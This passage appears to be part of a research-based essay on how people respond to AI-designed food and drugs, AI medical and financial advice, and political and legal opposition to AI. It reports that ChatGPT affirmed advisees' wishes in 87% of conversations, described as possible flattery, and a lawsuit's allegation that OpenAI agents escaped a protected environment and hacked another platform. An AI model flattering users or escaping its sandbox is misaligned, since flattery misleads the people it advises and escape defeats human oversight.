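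Ruan and colleagues thought people might see AI as a way for companies to cut costs at their customers' expense. Participants did suspect this more of companies that used AI, but the suspicion, and the doubts it raised about the company's motives, accounted for only 0.09 points of the 0.70-point drop in purchase intention for wine. Reputation mattered more. Using AI lowered purchase intention by 0.83 points when participants read that a rice wine company ranked last for taste and quality, but by only 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when they read that it ranked first. This pattern would be strange if people mainly objected that AI makes food unnatural, because a good ranking doesn't make a wine any more natural.

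### The Stanford burgers

In *Generative artificial intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026) of Stanford University describe training an AI model on 2,216 burger recipes from a cooking website. The model learned to reverse a process that scrambled the recipes step by step, so it could start from random noise and produce new lists of ingredients and amounts. The researchers generated a million recipes and, from those that differed enough from existing ones, chose the recipes that came up most often, assuming that these would also taste best.

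They served five of the model's burgers and a Big Mac to 101 people at a restaurant in San Francisco. The tasters rated each burger from 1 to 7 without knowing which was which.

| Burger | Overall liking | Flavour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Mac | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Second "delicious" design | 5.7 | 5.8 | about the same as the Big Mac |
| Mushroom design | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Bean design | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

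The other "delicious" design also scored 5.8 for flavour. These 0.4-point leads are only just statistically significant, and the researchers made 15 comparisons with the Big Mac (five burgers on three ratings each), so one of the leads could easily be luck. A safer conclusion is that the two tastiest designs were at least level with a Big Mac.

The chefs deserve some of the credit. The model listed ingredients and quantities but gave no instructions, so an executive chef decided how to season, cook and assemble the burgers, and other chefs then made them. The Big Mac came from McDonald's, and a fresh burger from a restaurant kitchen might beat it whoever wrote the recipe. To show that AI had designed a better burger, the same chefs would also have had to cook some human recipes.

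Because the tasters didn't know that AI was involved, their ratings don't measure how they would react to a label. Someone who reads "designed by AI" on a menu may order something else. If she orders the burger, the label could still affect how much she enjoys it. Conlon and Schwardmann dealt with this problem in their market for computer games by revealing each game's designer to only some customers. The burger study would need a similar group of tasters who knew about the AI.

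The healthier designs also show that AI-designed food can fail even when people have no aversion to AI. The bean burger scored nearly twice as high as the Big Mac on an index of healthy eating, and its environmental impact was about a sixth as large. But tasters liked it 1.5 points less, and about half called it dry. That loss is about twice the one AI caused in the wine study, though the comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things. A company that wants people to eat such a burger should probably fix the texture before it worries about the label.

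### Which foods will meet resistance

A burger, soup or biscuit that AI designed from familiar ingredients should meet little resistance, because people make it in the usual way. Some customers will object to AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs. Traditional products that people value for their craft are an exception. Their makers may lose customers if they advertise that AI has replaced skilled workers, though they might lose about as many if they advertised that ordinary machines had done so.

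SRW Laboratories, a New Zealand company, is working with Insilico, the developer of rentosertib, on supplements for healthy ageing. A useful plant extract picked out by AI is as natural as any other herbal remedy, so people who prefer natural things may be happy to buy it. But American supplements don't need FDA approval, so naturalness bias could lead some people to choose an AI-designed supplement that hasn't been through large trials over an AI-designed drug that has.

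Cultivated meat will meet resistance whether or not AI is involved. If an AI system found a much cheaper mixture of nutrients for growing the cells, the meat would still be illegal in Florida, because the state's law covers meat grown from cells. People who find the meat disgusting would have no new reason to eat it, although a lower price might win over some who are merely reluctant.

For crops, the breeding method is likely to matter far more than who planned it. A plant breeder can use AI to predict which two tomato plants to cross, and the offspring is a conventional tomato. If AI instead suggests a small edit to the tomato's DNA, the European Union's looser rules for gene editing will probably cover it, though some shoppers will still object. If scientists insert a gene for an entirely new protein, the crop will fall under the older, stricter rules and probably meet the most opposition,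 whether AI or a person invented the protein.

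## Services delivered by AI

Patients may never learn that AI designed their pills, but they know when they are asking a chatbot for advice instead of a doctor. Many people say they trust chatbots less than doctors, but a great many use them anyway.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion means choosing a human's judgment over an algorithm's when the algorithm does at least as well. It differs from naturalness bias, because a radiologist's reading of an X-ray is no more natural than an AI system's. Algorithm aversion is harder to distinguish from human-origin preference. Suppose a patient chooses a radiologist over an equally accurate AI system. If she wrongly thinks the radiologist makes fewer mistakes, good accuracy figures could change her mind. They won't if she knows the two are equally accurate but wants a person to look at her scan.

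Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey made the term "algorithm aversion" well known in 2015. According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), they found that people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and moved them further towards advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Most of these participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain the difference.

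*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants to find out for which tasks people prefer AI to humans. Coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task compared with people, and how much the task seemed to need attention to the individual. The table splits the tasks at the median of each rating and gives the average preference in standard deviations. A positive number means that people preferred AI.

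| AI's apparent capability | Less need for individual attention | More need for individual attention |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| Lower | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Patients often prefer a human doctor to diagnose skin cancer, even when AI is more accurate, because they feel that the decision requires an understanding of their own circumstances, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). People tend to prefer AI for tasks that MIT Sloan says don't require personal treatment, such as forecasting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting.

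These studies date from 2000 to 2022, so they mostly concern much weaker AI than people use now. The evidence conflicts on whether aversion persists when people make real choices. In these studies, aversion was stronger when researchers measured behaviour than when they measured attitudes, whereas *Not all AI is created equal* found less resistance in more realistic studies. At least one result from real sales supports the first finding. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported that a chatbot sold as well as professional salespeople, but that customers bought less once it disclosed that it was a machine.

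Ratings of current chatbots can be much more favourable. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and others did not discuss it. Those who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than those who talked to a person did. However, the human advisers had no special expertise and wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525.

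The advice also had no reliable effect on donations, which averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. Part of ChatGPT's appeal may have been flattery, since it affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, while the human advisers did so in 47%.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, wrote the same financial advice in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum. They divided 285 American adults into groups that saw correct labels, wrong labels or no labels. The group without labels rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of ten measures, including trust, and correct labels changed these ratings little. So some apparent aversion to AI advice may be a dislike of how AI systems write, which companies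 can change.

### The same medical advice with different labels

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a doctor had edited, but some participants thought they were written by a doctor, some by an AI, and some by a doctor and an AI together.

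In the first of two experiments, the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's reliability by 0.28 standard deviations and of its empathy by 0.27. A randomly chosen person from the doctor group would find the advice more reliable than a randomly chosen person from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

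The second experiment used a representative British sample, and people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had been involved. At the end they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. Nearly equal shares did so, 18.5% in the AI group and 19.3% in the doctor group. Saving a link commits nobody to anything, but it was the only behaviour the study measured, and it showed no aversion to AI.

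The lower ratings may be rational. Someone who can't judge medical advice has to rely partly on who wrote it, and a doctor has years of training and can lose their licence. A physician had checked this advice, but readers in the AI group didn't know that.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of an answer's text from that of the label giving its source. They used real questions from an online medical forum, with physicians' posted answers and answers by ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 Americans read one answer, with a true or false label, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

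| Real author | Labelled as a physician's | Labelled as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | 3.12 | 2.76 |

Labeling an answer as the chatbot's lowered its rating by 0.36 points, whoever had written it, but the chatbot's text was rated 0.82 points higher than the physicians'. People therefore trusted the chatbot more than the physicians when the labels were accurate. As in the market for computer games, quality mattered more than the label. But the physicians were answering strangers on a forum, and coders found their replies much more hurried than ChatGPT's. A patient's own doctor would probably do better. The readers also couldn't judge which answers were medically correct.

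In a more recent experiment, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, asked 1,502 American adults to rate the credibility of health advice from 1 to 5. Advice attributed to a human nurse still rated highest, averaging 3.53, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. Whether the advice fitted common sense mattered about as much as who gave it.

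People who were more sceptical of doctors tended to think the AI nurse was more competent. AI might therefore reach some people who refuse vaccines because they distrust medical institutions. But the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT, the one of the two that people use.

The label also matters for emotional support. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants found the same AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Licensed clinicians showed a similar bias in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*. They could not tell AI-written psychological advice from an expert's, but they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it.

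### What patients say

The largest survey of patients is Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues' *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), which covers 13,806 people at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of these patients, 57.6% viewed AI in medicine favourably and about 10% unfavourably. The sample is not representative, because staff handed out the forms or displayed them in places such as waiting rooms. The survey ran between February and November 2023, when many respondents had probably never used a chatbot.

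The sickest patients were the most likely to have a negative view of AI in medicine, at 56% of those in very poor health compared with 7% of those in very good health. Busch and colleagues suggest that depression and bad experiences of care could explain some of the difference. Careless answers might explain some too. Only 203 patients reported very poor health, and 57 of them were among the 728 patients in Africa. On each of eleven questions about AI, between 51 and 80 of the patients in Africa chose the most negative answer, so some may have ticked the first box every time. But carelessness can't explain the whole difference, because even if we drop all 53 patients in very poor health who gave the most negative answer, 40% of the rest still had a negative view.

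This result is a reason not to assume that serious illness makes people welcome AI. It does not show that they would refuse it, because respondents gave a general opinion and were not offered a treatment.

One of several reasons patients give for their reluctance is uniqueness neglect, the belief that AI will overlook what is unusual about their own case. A woman who takes three medicines may worry that a chatbot's advice is meant for the average patient. Reis and colleagues think explaining how the AI uses a patient's information could help.

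Another reason some patients resist medical AI is that they want to know somebody understands them, and kind sentences from a machine can't provide that. The wording is evidently not the problem, since ChatGPT's answers seemed more empathic than the physicians' in Ruben and colleagues' experiment.

Accountability is a third concern. A patient can complain about or sue a doctor who misses a tumour, but it may be unclear who is responsible for a chatbot's mistake. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* reports a survey of men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer, in which 57.3% worried about errors in diagnosis or interpretation and 48.2% about a lack of human oversight. Just over half said they would trust AI more if it proved more accurate than doctors, but only 31.8% said they would if it proved equally accurate, so some of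 them would hold AI to a higher standard than a doctor.

*Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) described imaginary hospital AI systems to 3,030 people from a random sample of the German population. Reliability affected support more than any other feature that varied between the descriptions, and people wanted the AI to be more reliable than current care. Whether the AI worked with doctors or on its own mattered much less.

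### Whether a doctor's supervision helps

In Reis and colleagues' experiments, people rated advice from a doctor working with AI no more reliable or empathic than advice from AI alone, so supervision did not remove the penalty. Doctors can also lose patients' confidence by mentioning AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated their willingness to make an appointment with a doctor who was described to them. The average was 3.61 points when the description did not mention AI, 3.16 when the doctor used AI for diagnosis, and 3.32 when the doctor used it only for administration. Using AI for paperwork is very unlikely to make a doctor worse at medicine, so the lower rating for administrative use looks like a reaction to the word "AI".

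Other studies find that supervision makes people more willing to use medical AI. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,000 American adults, who were more likely to choose medical AI when a clinician was present or when the AI performed better. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* found that professional oversight multiplied the odds of intending to use an AI device by 1.47, and regulatory approval by 1.73. If half of patients would otherwise have intended to use the device, oversight would raise that share to roughly 60% and approval would raise it to roughly 63%.

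The studies asked different questions. Bracic and colleagues asked respondents to judge AI systems, and respondents found a system more attractive when a clinician was involved. A patient who expected an ordinary doctor may see any mention of AI as a step down. Who makes the final decision may also matter. Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI much more after being assured that humans would make the decision. Busch and colleagues asked patients to suppose that AI was as accurate as doctors. Of those who answered, 72.9% wanted doctors and AI to work on the diagnosis, with the doctor making the final decision. Only 6.6% wanted doctors to work without AI, and 4.4% wanted AI to work alone.

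### How many people use AI services

Landrum and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. OpenAI has an incentive to report a large number, and "wellness" can include minor questions, such as how to stretch. But independent surveys also find heavy use. In the Ohio State poll, for example, 51% of respondents said they had made an important health decision using AI without consulting a professional.

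Fewer people say they use AI for therapy. In a 2025 study led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 Ipsos survey in which nearly one in five Britons had used AI for personal advice.

In some places, almost all students use AI for schoolwork. In a survey published in early 2025 by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 88% of undergraduates had used AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Good figures for law are harder to find, but court cases show some use. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of cases involving citations that AI had invented. Many came from people representing themselves.

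People often use AI to supplement professional advice instead of replacing it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* studied people who had used AI to diagnose themselves. When their doctor disagreed with the AI's diagnosis, most asked for an explanation or saw another doctor, and few sided with the AI.

Heavy use also doesn't prove that a service is good. In 2025, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed an AI system's personal advice but that the advice did not improve their well-being, so someone who declines that kind of advice may lose nothing.

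### An answer now or a doctor in three weeks

People can use AI services heavily and still distrust them, because their alternatives in daily life differ from those in surveys. Survey respondents are usually asked whether they would rather have a doctor or an AI system, as if both were available on the same terms. At home in the evening, the alternative to a chatbot is often a long wait, a search engine or nothing.

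A hypothetical patient with an itchy rash would value a doctor's answer today at $150 and a chatbot's at only $90, because she trusts the chatbot less and it can't examine her. The chatbot is free, while seeing the doctor costs her $50 in fees and lost time. Each week of itching and worry costs her another $20.

| Choice | Calculation | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor today | $150 − $50 | $100 |
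| Chatbot today | $90 | $90 |
| Doctor in three weeks | $150 − $50 − $60 | $40 |

A patient can truthfully tell a pollster that she prefers doctors and still ask a chatbot because the first appointment is in three weeks. She would do the same for any wait longer than half a week. She would wait the three weeks only if distrust reduced the value of the chatbot's answer to below $40.

She may not have to choose, because she can ask the chatbot now and keep the appointment. But a reassuring answer could lead her to cancel. If the rash is an early sign of something serious, the chatbot's mistake could harm her far more than three weeks of itching would.

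Asking a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of trust. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* similarly argues that people may act as though they trust something when refusing to trust it has worse consequences than trusting it. In Zhou, Hoda and Ling's *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), only 16.4% of 275 Australians had high trust in AI in health care, but 68.4% would rather have an AI-written summary of a consultation than no summary.

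Price matters even more for therapy and law, where an hour with a professional often costs over $100 and a chatbot may cost nothing. Privacy can draw people to AI or put them off it. A teenager may tell a chatbot what he would be ashamed to tell a counsellor or his parents, yet 53.2% of the patients in Busch and colleagues' survey worried that AI would put their personal data at risk. These patients were thinking about what institutions might do with their records, while the teenager is more worried about being judged by someone he knows.

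If professionals' waiting times and prices fell, some users would go back to them. Where doctors are scarce, aversion to AI probably has little effect, because people will use whatever they can get unless laws or rules stop them. Some American states have barred AI therapy, and some school districts have barred classroom AI.

### Where people will want a human

People will probably insist on a human when a decision is serious, depends on their own circumstances and needs somebody to answer for it. Examples include surgery, cancer diagnosis and the defense of someone who could go to prison. They will also want a human when the relationship is much of what they are paying for, as in long-term therapy or the care of a dying parent. In these relationship-based services, the demand for a human reflects human-origin preference more than algorithm aversion, so better AI may not change it.

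Few people are likely to object to AI that translates, books appointments, explains a lease or helps with an equation. Many patients also accept AI that assists a doctor. In Busch and colleagues' survey, 67.9% welcomed AI as a second opinion for doctors and 59.3% supported using it to analyse X-rays.

In much of medicine, then, people want a human in charge, and how much this limits the benefit of AI depends on how long the human takes. If a doctor spends 15 minutes on a case alone but only 5 minutes checking an AI's work, she can treat three times as many patients. If checking takes 12 minutes, she can treat only 25% more, and most of the patients who were waiting three weeks for an appointment will still have to wait.

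## Political opposition to AI and the goods it makes

Political opponents of AI usually want laws, contracts or court orders, which also bind people who would happily use it, whereas a patient who insists on a human doctor leaves everyone else free to ask a chatbot. Many of these opponents object to how the AI industry behaves, or fear what it will do next, but don't mind that AI made a product.

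### The industry and the product

Imagining the same harm without AI helps to separate objections to the AI industry from objections to the goods AI makes. A woman who lives beside a noisy data centre would be just as annoyed if its computers processed bank payments. A novelist whose books an AI company copied without permission would also object to a company that sold pirated paperbacks. Illustrators who lose their jobs to software are no better off than if cheaper illustrators abroad had taken them. Other people worry that a few companies will become too powerful, or that AI systems will escape human control. These are all objections to the industry. Someone who refuses a well-tested pill because AI designed it, but would take the same pill if a chemist had designed it, objects to the product.

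Hostility to the AI industry is common in the United States. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports an October poll in which 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the country. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten opposed a data centre near them, 48% strongly.

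In the ABC poll, 73% of respondents also saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 54% that it would increase inequality and 33% that it would cause human extinction. None of these dangers concerns naturalness, but the pollsters chose the list, so the answers don't show whether people care about it.

People are less negative about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. In the same poll, 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, so at least 8% thought it was bad for society but not for themselves. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that a majority used AI at least once a day, but that opinion of data centres was overwhelmingly unfavourable. Only 16% named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December but far below the share who named the cost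 of living. A September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances.

Views of AI in medicine vary with the task and with income. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report that 12% wanted AI to have no part in translating for patients, while 46% wanted it to have no part in decisions on insurance claims. Among upper-income adults, 55% thought AI would lead to better health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. This fits Amodei's fear that the people with the least will opt out. But poorer patients may also have good reason to expect that they will get AI instead of a doctor, while richer patients get both.

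None of these polls asked whether people would refuse a proven product only because AI made it. Quinnipiac University (2026) came fairly close by asking Americans to suppose that AI was more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. 14% wanted to rely on a human alone, 81% wanted both and 3% wanted AI alone. The 14% is a rough upper estimate of how many people reject AI itself for this task, since some of those respondents may not have believed that AI was more accurate.

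Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees the 81% as a sign of distrust too, but it can be sensible to want both AI and a doctor. If AI missed 5% of tumours and a doctor missed 10%, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only 0.5%, though they would raise more false alarms.

### Moral opposition to AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* is the most direct test of whether people oppose AI on moral grounds whatever its benefits. In representative samples of Americans, between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on its use. Most opponents said that benefits would not change their minds, that using AI a little was as wrong as using it a lot, and that it was wrong everywhere. The share of the public who are moral absolutists can therefore be no higher than 44% for the least popular use and 6% for the most popular.

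These answers have the same weakness as the surveys on genetically modified food, because an opponent may be unable to imagine AI being beneficial. But the researchers also observed behaviour, inviting participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. Each additional standard deviation in how much participants had moralised AI was associated with 42% less use of it.

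This is better evidence than another questionnaire, though it doesn't prove that moral beliefs caused the avoidance. People who find AI unreliable or awkward to use might both avoid it and come to think it wrong. Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory did the research, stresses in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that moralisers are a minority "despite how loud they are". *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral*, by the polling firm Verasight, reports a similar spread of opinion in early 2025, with 36% calling AI more immoral than moral but only 8% calling it extremely immoral.

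Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about AI in 940 occupations. Each participant rated some of the occupations twice, once for AI as it was and once for AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the public supported automating 30% of occupations with AI as it was and 58% with the better, cheaper AI. Better performance did not change people's minds about a small group of jobs, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

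For most work, people therefore seem to care more about how well AI performs than about whether its use is wrong in principle. The jobs they wanted to protect involve care or spiritual leadership, and designing a molecule involves neither. Support for automating the other occupations might be weaker in practice, because a participant who imagines a better and cheaper AI accountant does not have to watch a friend lose a job to it.

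### What opponents have achieved

Illinois passed one of the strictest limits on an AI service in August 2025. Its law bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork and other support. The state's professional regulator and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the law. The regulator said it would protect patients from unqualified AI products and protect the jobs of qualified providers. Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier.

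People in Illinois can still tell ChatGPT about their depression, because the law covers services that companies offer as therapy. It may therefore do more to stop companies from building therapy chatbots than to stop people from using general ones.

Disclosure rules can reduce the use of AI without forbidding it. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, AI-generated figures that look like real people but do not depict anyone in particular. An advertiser who expects viewers to dislike the disclosure may hire an actor instead. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the law, and its backers argued that it would protect consumers from deception and performers from replacement. California's AI Transparency Act, which also aims to prevent deception, requires the largest providers of AI image, video and audio generators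 to mark their output and offer a free detection tool.

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, Education Week reported. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. The usual argument for such limits is that children don't learn to write or reason if a chatbot does their homework. This objection doesn't depend on AI being artificial, since a pupil who copies her brother's essay learns just as little. But a ban on all student use also stops a pupil from asking a chatbot to explain fractions.

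Unions have mostly won limits on employers. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 to protect its members' pay and credit. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios cannot require writers to use AI, or reduce a writer's credit by treating AI-written text as if a person had written it. SAG-AFTRA's contract that year required studios to get actors' consent and pay them before making digital copies of them. A company that has not signed these contracts can still release a film made entirely by AI.

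Consumer boycotts have achieved less. In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, who runs the language app Duolingo, announced that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Angry users with no central organiser urged each other on social media to delete the app, mainly because of the lost jobs. Daily users that summer were still up about 40% on a year earlier. This growth was near the bottom of the company's forecast, and von Ahn attributed part of the shortfall to the reaction.

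Some employees resist AI in private. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a software vendor's survey in which 29% of employees admitted to such sabotage. Of those, 30% (about 9% of all respondents) said they feared for their jobs. Most of the supposed saboteurs gave other reasons.

Four non-profit organisations made the broadest demand in a lawsuit they filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They are suing under California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include trying to build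 superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

The nonprofits' stated reason for suing is safety. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform. It also alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) adds that the models could spread biological weapons.

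The lawsuit has not restricted anything so far. Amodei expects very capable general models to do much of the research on new medicines, so if the lawsuit succeeds, it could delay them even though the plaintiffs are not complaining about medicines. It would probably have little effect on specialised software like the software that designed the Cambridge vaccine.

### A shared label

If people have one general attitude to everything called "AI", anger about data centres could make them reluctant to take an AI-designed drug. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* provides some support for this, since a single underlying attitude best explained how its participants judged several applications. Patients' lower opinion of doctors who used AI only for administration also looked like a reaction to the word "AI". In a survey by the web publishing company WordPress VIP, 60% of American adults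 said that "AI" in a brand's messages put them off, according to Spider's Web's *Ludzie mają dość. Nowe badanie to lektura obowiązkowa producentów elektroniki* (2026). Some of them may simply be tired of advertisers who boast about AI.

However, a general attitude to AI does not make people judge every use alike. Outright opposition still ranged from 6% to 44% across uses. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people accepted AI for personal health more readily than AI that would replace workers. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites another study in which perceived benefits affected acceptance more than perceived risks did. Someone who hates chatbots may therefore think less of an AI-designed cancer drug than other people do, but still take it because it could save their life.

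Customers also have to see the "AI" label before it can turn them against a product. Companies often advertise that an app or a refrigerator uses AI, but drug companies need not state in a prescription drug's official information that AI was used to design it. The label is therefore more likely to spread hostility to consumer gadgets and creative work than to medicines, unless legislators require drug companies to disclose AI design.

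### Threatened professions

Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists could also combine against AI, with a profession that fears for its income as the bootleggers. The Illinois therapy law fits this pattern well. Social workers supported it, the regulator openly mentioned jobs, and therapy is one of the few occupations that the public wants to protect from AI however good AI gets. New York's law on synthetic performers brought together a union and people who dislike deceptive advertising.

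The same professions often want to use AI themselves, which limits the restrictions they will ask for. Illinois let therapists keep using AI for administrative work, and the writers' contract lets writers use it if the studio agrees. Doctors could support a rule requiring a doctor to check an AI system's diagnosis, but they have little reason to support a ban on tools that save them time.

No group has an obvious financial interest in blocking AI-designed drugs. The chemists whose work AI might replace are few, and their employers expect to profit from AI. A drug company could lobby against a rival's AI-designed drug, but it probably wants to use AI for its own. The threat of opposition from professions therefore seems small for most medicines. It is much larger for therapy, law, teaching and acting, where workers whose jobs are at risk have unions or licensing boards.

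### Party identity

Hostility could also spread if opposing AI became part of belonging to a political party. People might then refuse a product because of who supports it, and officials might obstruct products their voters dislike, as has happened with mRNA vaccines.

Opinion on AI shows signs of dividing by party. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats thought AI was bad for society, compared with 47% of Republicans. Most Democrats (55%) also said it was bad for them personally, while 57% of Republicans said it was good for them. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and appeared with the industry's leaders at the White House, so Democrats who dislike him could come to see AI as his project.

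But Republicans and Democrats still agree on a good deal. Majorities of both saw a high risk of hacking and of job losses. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports growing concern about AI's effect on the environment. Boudreau found that many Americans trusted neither party to handle AI and data centres. Alexander's *American opposition to AI grows* (2026) reports that the Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg called the movement against data centres "bottom up", so politicians seem to be following voters more than leading them.

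When the parties agree about AI, party loyalty is less likely to make people refuse an AI-made drug. But if both parties' voters are hostile to AI, neither party gains much by defending it, and a restriction can pass more easily.

Age may matter as much as party. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had worsened most among young adults, after two years of improvement. Amodei's guess that opting out will fade may still be right, but the reason would not be that older people die, since younger people view AI more negatively.

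### Restrictions that an informed public might want

Better information would not answer every objection, because some of the harms are real and some of the disputes are about consent. *Fortune* reports that Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found slower wage growth but no change in employment in occupations where people use Claude heavily. Other causes could explain the slower growth, but a worker who worries about her pay is not obviously mistaken.

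Opposition to training AI on copyrighted work without explicit consent seems unlikely to come mainly from ignorance, since many people who work on AI share it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI. Ninety percent of the public respondents were opposed, as were 64% of the practitioners, who understand the technology and often benefit professionally from fewer restrictions. The researchers recruited participants through email lists and social media, so neither figure is reliable for a whole population.

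Some people who are optimistic about AI also want rules. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little, as did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. An informed public could welcome new drugs made by AI and still want AI companies to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

It would probably also want to know when AI is involved in important decisions. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% thought it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when AI is used in their care. Gleeson (2026), in *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, reports that 53% felt they had little or no control over that use. Wanting this information doesn't have to reflect bias, since a patient may use it to seek a second opinion or keep her records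 private. Requiring disclosure for billing software would be harder to justify, because she could do little with the information.

Informed voters might well support rules that require consent to copy an actor's face or voice, and that make data centres pay for the power lines and water they need. Neither rule would take a useful medicine off the market. Voters' support for a freeze on frontier models would depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is, and well-informed people disagree about that. If the plaintiffs in San Francisco are right about the danger, a freeze might be worth the delay to medicine.

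The Illinois therapy ban is harder to defend in its present form because it has no exception for chatbots shown to be safe. Companies should have to provide that evidence, since dangerous advice can seriously harm a suicidal person. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues at Dartmouth College reported a trial of a specially built therapy chatbot with 210 adults. Symptoms of depression fell more among those who used it for four weeks than among those on a waiting list. This suggests that such products are worth testing, but the trial was short and did not compare the chatbot with a therapist, so it does not justify unsupervised use. A legislature could require good trials and human help in emergencies instead of a licensed professional in every case.

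## Tests of persuasion: information, labels, names and tasting

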